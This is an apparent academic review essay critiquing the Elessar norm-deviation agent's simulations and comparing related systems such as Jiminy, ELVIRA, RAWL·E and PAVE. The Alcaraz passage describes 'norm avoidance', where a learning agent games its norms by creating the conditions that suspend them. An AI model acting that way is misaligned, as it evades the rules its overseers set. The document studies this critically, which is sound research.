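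How many runs are needed is a separate issue. Pangallo, Giachini and Vandin (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking of NetLogo Models*, point out that runs with different random seeds are independent observations, but steps within one run are not. When they reanalysed a model of ancient settlements in Arizona, they needed up to 600 runs to get reliable averages for its most volatile periods, though 20 were enough for the stable ones.

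Elessar's three runs are few by comparison, but they may well be enough to estimate the averages because its society is much simpler. Its agents don't learn, and where people go next doesn't depend on what anyone shared, so one decision has no effect on later ones. Ajmeri and colleagues could have shown whether three runs were enough by reporting how much the results differed between them.

More runs would not reduce the uncertainty about people's preferences, because all the preferences come from 58 students and copying each student ten times adds no information about anyone else. Building societies from different random subsets of the students would show how far the results depend on who took the survey.

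### The missing rivals

Ajmeri and colleagues write that the majority rule "corresponds to majority voting and utility maximization", but their results contradict the claim that it maximises utility. A rule that maximised total utility would have the highest total in every interaction and, because decisions don't affect later ones, the highest average over the whole simulation. But Elessar has a higher average than the majority rule in three of the four societies. The majority rule counts how many people prefer each policy and ignores how strongly they prefer it.

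The majority rule may also be a weak baseline because it can produce ties when few people are present. Ajmeri and colleagues don't report how many companions a typical interaction involves. If only contacts count as companions, a person with ten contacts spread over eight places would have one or two companions at a time. When two people disagree there is no majority, and the paper gives no rule for breaking the tie.

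A true total-utility rule and a pure maximin rule would have been equally easy to include. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues had already proposed a total-utility rule in their 2018 column, as part of Valar, a framework whose agents choose the action with the highest weighted sum of everyone's values.

Each would match or beat Elessar on the measure it is designed for. Including them would show how much average experience Elessar gives up to protect the worst-off, and how much of the possible protection it achieves. Without them, the simulations show that Elessar is better than three fairly crude rules, but not that VIKOR is a good way to combine the two aims.

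Varying k, which can reverse the Times Square decision, would have helped answer the same question. The thesis fixes k at 0.5. The 2020 paper doesn't give the value used in its simulations or compare different values.

### Norms and real users

The paper is about agents that deal with social norms, but none of its measures counts how often the agents keep or break one. The thesis mentions only one norm in the simulated society, which commits people to protect their companions' privacy. The 2020 paper doesn't list any norms or sanctions for the simulations, and its utility tables come from students' preferences. The experiments therefore test how Elessar combines people's values, but they don't show when its agents depart from norms or whether they have good reasons to. The group had tracked compliance and sanctions in its earlier work on Arnor, so it knew how to measure such departures.

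Ajmeri and colleagues discuss three threats to their conclusions. The first is that a simulation may not reflect real life, so they base theirs on data from real users. That makes the starting preferences more realistic, but no real person used Gimli, was scolded for a post or judged an agent's choice afterwards.

The second threat is that people may experience a decision differently from how they imagined it in a survey. Ajmeri and colleagues used detailed scenarios to make the answers more natural. This probably helps with familiar places such as a library, but less with hurricanes and drug rehabilitation, which few of the students are likely to have experienced.

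Their third concern is that the students may not represent the wider population, so they built the three societies with different attitudes. Those societies vary the mix of cautious and casual people but reuse the same students' answers. A cautious computer science student may want different things from a cautious grandparent, or from someone hiding from a violent partner. The results hold when the mix of attitudes changes, but the simulations can't show whether they hold for people other than these students.

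### The earlier version of the experiment

Ajmeri's thesis reports nearly the same experiment for Yumbo, Elessar's predecessor, again with 58 students, 580 agents, 2,000 steps, three runs and the same rival rules. In the mixed society, Yumbo produced an average experience of 1.361, compared with 1.286 for the primary-user rule, 1.106 for the most restrictive rule and 1.339 for the majority rule. The worst experience under Yumbo was 0.767, compared with 0.579, 0.472 and 0.570 for the same three rules. Both versions therefore show a small average gain and a larger gain for the worst-off person.

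The sizes of the numbers in the thesis and the 2020 paper aren't comparable, because the utility tables changed. The student shown in the thesis has no negative utilities, while the one in the 2020 paper loses half a point of recognition when visiting rehab with friends. Every average for worst experience is above zero in the thesis and below zero in the 2020 paper. The thesis also defines fairness by the gap within a single interaction, not over a period. By that measure, Yumbo scored 1.05 in the mixed society and its rivals scored between 0.78 and 0.83.

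The two versions disagree about which society suits the majority rule. These are the average experiences:

| Version | Rule | Cautious | Conscientious | Casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | Yumbo | 1.535 | 1.329 | 1.242 |
| Thesis | Majority | 1.551 | 1.318 | 1.176 |
| 2020 paper | Elessar | 1.253 | 1.304 | 1.383 |
| 2020 paper | Majority | 1.200 | 1.277 | 1.387 |

The majority rule narrowly wins in the cautious society in the thesis, but in the casual society in the 2020 paper. The order of the societies is also reversed, with the cautious society having the highest average under every rule in the thesis and the lowest under every rule in the paper. A swap of the labels "cautious" and "casual" in one version would explain both reversals, but the new utility tables might explain them too. Neither document mentions the change.

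The 2020 paper seems to contain a remark left over from the earlier results. Ajmeri and colleagues write that in a cautious society the majority rule gave the highest social experience but the least fairness. That matches the thesis, where the majority rule's fairness of 1.18 is the lowest of the four. But it contradicts the paper's own table, in which Elessar has the highest social experience in the cautious society and the most restrictive rule has the lowest fairness.

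The reporting contains other slips. According to a caption in the 2020 paper, Elessar yields higher social experience than its rivals in all three single-attitude societies, but the text correctly places it second in the casual one. The table for the mixed society ranks the primary-user rule above the majority rule on fairness, while the accompanying plot shows the reverse.

The description of the network is also inconsistent. If 580 people have ten ties each, there should be 2,900 ties, but both versions report 3,445, which would fit 689 people. None of these slips changes Elessar's lead for the worst-off person, but they would make the experiment hard to reproduce exactly.

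Ajmeri and colleagues also state in the abstract that their results are stable across societies of different sizes and levels of connectedness, and the thesis makes the same claim for Yumbo. To support this, neither the paper nor the thesis gives figures for any network other than the one with 580 agents. The thesis does include a table of such figures for Poros, the group's earlier system, covering sparse and dense networks of 250 and 1,000 agents.

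## Other systems that decide when a norm should give way

Several other groups have designed agents that face the same choice as Gimli. Their systems differ from Elessar in whose values they consider, how they resolve conflicts between people, and which reasons they accept for breaking a norm.

### Settling conflicts by argument

Value-based argumentation, a method from research on AI and law, treats a norm as a way of protecting certain values. The agent builds arguments for and against each action and labels each argument with the value at stake. One argument can defeat another only if its value ranks at least as high as the other's. The agent may break a norm when following it would damage the values the norm is meant to protect.

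British drivers keep to the left, a rule that serves safety and keeps traffic moving. If a parked van blocks the lane, a driver who obeys the rule has to stop. When the other lane is empty, moving into it gets the driver past the van without reducing safety. When a car is coming, most people would put safety first and wait. Driving along the pavement would also get the driver past the van, but might injure pedestrians, so the driver has to consider how to break the rule as well as whether to.

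Elessar's notation records who owes what to whom, but not what a norm is for. An Elessar agent can therefore break a norm because other values outweigh it, but can't recognise that the norm isn't serving its purpose.

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, use argumentation to combine the norms of several stakeholders, including a machine's manufacturer, its users and the legal system. Their design, Jiminy, is an adviser inside the machine. If the stakeholders all agree that an action is ethical, the machine takes it. Otherwise it compares their arguments.

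In their example, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or call the police as well. The arguments are:

- Parents: the house should tell them and leave the police out of it.
- Manufacturer: the house should protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report.
- Law: a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally, and the police should know.
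- Teenager: smoking for medical reasons isn't illegal.

The house has observed that the smoking is recreational, which defeats the teenager's argument. That leaves the legal argument against those of the parents and the manufacturer. Liao and colleagues rank the values involved, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. Under their democratic principle, one side wins if it can match every value on the other side with one that ranks at least as high. The legal side wins because legality outranks every other value, so the house calls the police. Under their elitist principle, which in effect compares the lowest-ranked value on each side, the two sides tie because both include health.

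Under the democratic principle, no number of lower values can outweigh the top one, so whoever ranks the values largely decides the case. Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given. They expect certification authorities to supply rankings eventually, and suggest that users could set their own in non-critical systems. A location-sharing app would probably qualify, in which case the protection of Harold's privacy would depend on how highly Frank ranked it.

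Ajmeri and colleagues object that Jiminy treats a decision as ethical if all users agree on it, even if it is unfair. This is a reasonable criticism of the unanimity step, but it doesn't describe the smart-home case, where the parents and the manufacturer lose. That case has a different fairness problem. The teenager has the most at stake but contributes only a factual claim with no value attached, so the ranking ignores the teenager's interests. An Elessar agent would score the teenager's values separately. Liao and colleagues list fair treatment of stakeholders as an open problem. For example, a user who submits norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may have an unfair advantage.

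Jiminy has an advantage over a score because it gives reasons. The house can explain that the law required a report, that legality outranked the parents' concerns, and that the medical exception failed because the smoking was recreational. A teenager with a prescription would know to challenge that last point. Gimli's result for telling only Grace is a Q of 0.17, which doesn't give Frank a reason he could dispute. A developer could use the table of regrets to explain that a public post would have sacrificed too much of Harold's privacy, but Ajmeri and colleagues don't propose this.

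The 2019 paper on Jiminy has no experiments. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, builds on Jiminy with advisers that use argumentation to supervise an agent as it learns by trial and error. Alcaraz also identifies a danger called norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms. It might bring about the circumstances that suspend a norm, much as someone might seek a prescription just to get the exemption it brings.

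### Adding up what people want

ELVIRA is an agent for a problem close to Gimli's. Someone wants to post a photo of several friends, who disagree about who should see it. Mosca and Such (2021), in *ELVIRA*, give each friend an agent that scores every possible audience in two ways:

- The utility score goes up for each person the friend wants to reach and down for each one left out, with close contacts counting more. Unwanted viewers add to the score if the friend is relaxed about the photo and subtract from it if not.
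- The value score uses four broad values from Schwartz's theory. The friend's top value is worth four points, the next three, and so on. The points are positive if the audience promotes the value and negative if it demotes it.

Each agent multiplies its two scores, and the uploader's agent adds up the results for all the friends.

Because the points are fixed, nobody can inflate a weight the way Frank and Harold could. But someone who cares about one value far more than the rest gets the same points as someone with only a slight preference. Several people's gains can also outweigh one person's serious loss in the total. As a safeguard, an offer takes effect only if every friend in the photo accepts it, whereas Gimli never asks Harold.

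Multiplying the scores creates a problem that Mosca and Such don't mention when they introduce the formula. In their example, Zoe wants a small audience. A larger one demotes her two most important values, so her value score for it is negative. If the unwanted viewers count for more than the people she wanted to reach, her utility is negative too. Multiplying a utility of −2 by a value score of −6 would then add 12 points in favour of the audience she objects to. The software would need an extra rule to prevent this.

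Mosca and Such report that ELVIRA achieved the best trade-off between utility and values in simulations. Participants in a user study found its recommendations more acceptable than those of existing methods and its explanations more satisfactory. Elessar has no comparable evidence from people who judged its choices. However, ELVIRA doesn't represent norms, so it doesn't address when to break one.

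Mosca and Such build the total into their method, but Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, make the choice between the total and the worst-off a setting. Pradeep Murukannaiah is an author of both this paper and Elessar. They look for a consensus on how much different values matter, which could supply the ranking that Jiminy needs. They test the method on data from a Dutch municipality's consultation on energy policy and from a survey of values across Europe. The best consensus is the one with the smallest distance from everyone's stated positions:

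distance = [sum of weight × |person's position − consensus|^p]^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula adds up all the disagreements, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call the utilitarian solution. A higher p gives large disagreements more influence. When p is infinite, only the largest disagreement counts, which they call the egalitarian solution.

Elessar's S and R correspond to the same two extremes, since S adds up the weighted regrets and R takes the largest. But Lera-Leri and colleagues measure how far people are from a consensus, while Elessar measures how much they lose from an action. The person furthest from a consensus may not be the one who loses most from it.

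The two methods also treat weights differently. In the formula above, a weight of 4 multiplies a single distance by 4 when p is 1, by 2 when p is 2, and by 1 when p is infinite, so the weights have no effect at the egalitarian extreme. Elessar keeps the weights in R. Without them, all three actions in its Times Square example would have the same R, and Gimli would instead post publicly because that action has the lowest S.

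An intermediate p could replace Elessar's blend of S and R. With p set to 2, an agent would square each weighted regret, add the squares and take the square root. For the published Times Square table, the scores are 4.03 for sharing with everyone, 4.24 for sharing with common friends and 3.00 for telling only Grace. If a developer removes the option of sharing with common friends, the other two score 4.00 and 3.00, so Gimli still tells only Grace, whereas the two options tie under Elessar's Q.

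A high p makes exaggeration more rewarding, though. Suppose five people with equal weights rate the importance of privacy at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 10. The consensus is the middle rating, 3, when p is 1, and the midpoint between the lowest and highest ratings, 6, when p is infinite. If the last person claims 20 instead of 10, the consensus stays at 3 when p is 1 but rises to 11 when p is infinite.

### Learning to help the worst-off

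RAWL·E is a design for agents that learn norms by trial and error instead of starting with them. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) write that Elessar's agents make ethical decisions but do not learn. A RAWL·E agent checks how its action affects the lowest well-being in the group. It gives itself a reward of 0.4 if the action raises that minimum and a penalty of 0.4 if it passes up a chance to do so. Woodgate and colleagues compare the penalty to guilt, which the Elessar paper had suggested as a topic for future work.

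They tested the design with groups of four agents gathering berries. In one scenario, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the other, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more than others. Agents can eat berries or throw them to one another. The comparison group consisted of standard learning agents, which also earned a reward for throwing berries but none for raising the minimum. These are the averages for the allotments over 2,000 runs:

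| Measure | Standard agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality in well-being (0 is equal) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Length of run, up to 50 steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The worst-off agent gained the most, and the total also rose. Healthy agents with spare berries also developed a norm of throwing some to neighbours who were doing badly. The differences in berries eaten were not statistically significant. Well-being includes the berries an agent is carrying as well as its health, so it rises as soon as the agent receives a berry, even if the agent never eats it. That may be why well-being improved more clearly than consumption.

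Woodgate and colleagues didn't test agents with an equal reward for raising the group's total well-being, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from looking after the worst-off in particular. Elessar's simulations also lack this obvious comparison.

RAWL·E is closer to maximin than Elessar is, because it identifies the person with the lowest overall well-being, whereas Elessar's R measures the largest loss on any single value. But RAWL·E's reward for raising the minimum is the same however much the minimum rises, and an agent can earn more by finding a berry for itself (0.8). RAWL·E's agents can also see one another's well-being exactly, which would be impossible for something like Harold's concern for privacy.

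Woodgate and colleagues also object to earlier systems that base ethical behaviour on people's preferences or on what they already do, because facts about how things are can't alone establish how things ought to be. If a society's existing norms are unjust, agents that learn from them may spread the injustice. Woodgate and colleagues therefore start from a principle that philosophers have argued for.

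They make this objection about other systems, without mentioning Elessar. Applying it to Elessar is an inference, but a natural one, because an Elessar agent starts from people's ratings of their own values.

A good reply is that Elessar doesn't treat the ratings as the answer. It combines them using a rule that gives extra weight to the largest loss, and the argument for that rule comes from Rawls, not from a survey. Likewise, in RAWL·E, an agent's health and supply of berries are facts that bear on what the agent ought to do only because the designers added maximin.

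The objection still applies to the ratings. Someone who has never had much privacy may have learned not to expect it and give it a low weight, and an Elessar agent would then protect their privacy less. RAWL·E avoids this by measuring well-being directly, but only because its designers decided what counts as well-being. Applying a philosophical principle still requires judgement. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, acknowledge that a single principle can give unintuitive results and that several principles can conflict.

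### Language models that judge when to break a rule

In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) study simulated people whose decisions are made by a language model. Before an agent breaks a rule, the model rates the legitimacy of doing so from 1 to 100, using three tests: following the rule must cause real harm, the violation must be as small as possible, and no permitted action can achieve the same result. If the rating falls below the agent's threshold, the agent must comply, however much it would gain from the violation.

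The agents live in a simulated town with traffic rules. When a fire broke out in a café, agents using PAVE and running on GPT-4o crossed against a red light 81 percent of the times they had the chance. Agents of an earlier design, without PAVE, did so 12 percent of the time. Yehia and colleagues traced the difference to the earlier agents' habit of rating socially unusual events above dangerous ones. Those agents gave the fire an average score of 29 out of 100, compared with 87 under PAVE. Much of the improvement in the fire scenario therefore came from noticing the danger rather than from better judgement about rules.

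A version of PAVE without the legitimacy threshold gives a clearer test of that judgement:

| Behaviour (GPT-4o) | PAVE | Without the threshold | Earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeying a traffic officer during the fire | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Copying jaywalkers when late for a meeting | 4% | 39% | 58% |

The threshold made the most difference when agents were late and saw others jaywalking. Yehia and colleagues tested the version without the threshold only on GPT-4o. They also tested the full PAVE design on three other models and got similar results, though the smallest, GPT-4o mini, did worse. All four models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

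Yehia and colleagues count obedience to the officer as a success, even when the officer holds people back during a fire and the agent's own rating favours crossing. Obeying is right only if the officer's judgment is sound, and they didn't test mistaken or conflicting orders. They also let the language model set each agent's threshold from its personality, so risk-takers get a lower one. This makes sense in a simulation of human behaviour, but being reckless doesn't give someone a better excuse for breaking a rule.

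PAVE's tests would change what Gimli does in Times Square. Elessar posts publicly against Harold's prohibition if the weight on his privacy is below 2. The post would fail PAVE's tests at any weight, because Frank wouldn't suffer real harm by complying and could tell only Grace instead. However, the tests apply only when there is a rule to break. If Harold had never forbidden public posts, the tests wouldn't protect him, but Elessar would still count his loss of privacy. An agent could use both methods, first ruling out unjustified violations and then comparing everyone's values across the remaining actions.

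### Changing the norm instead of breaking it

All of these systems choose an action in a particular situation. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), written by three of Elessar's four authors with other researchers, proposes that violations should also lead people to reconsider the norm. It describes a society of people and software as in equilibrium when its norms fit its members' values. When they no longer fit, the organisation in charge can revise the norms, and individuals can reflect on their values. For example, a rule that passengers must wear masks may need revision if most of them ignore it.

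They argue that a pattern of violations suggests a norm fits poorly, though a single violation may mean nothing. They would measure this misalignment over time to find when it should trigger a change. They also suggest that people and their agents could deliberately test a norm by breaking it in low-risk ways and explaining why. Poros agents already learned exceptions from one another's explanations, but the new proposal would also cover whether the norm serves people's values. High compliance wouldn't prove that it does, because people may comply only out of fear of sanctions.

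The paper is a research agenda with no experiments, and it leaves open how to calculate misalignment. The method matters for people like Harold. If thousands of Gimli users broke prohibitions on public posts, a count of violations alone would support dropping the prohibitions, although the people they protect might still value them just as much. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues say that measures for groups should account for minority values as well as majority ones. This again raises Elessar's problem of weighing one person's loss against other people's gains, but for a whole society.
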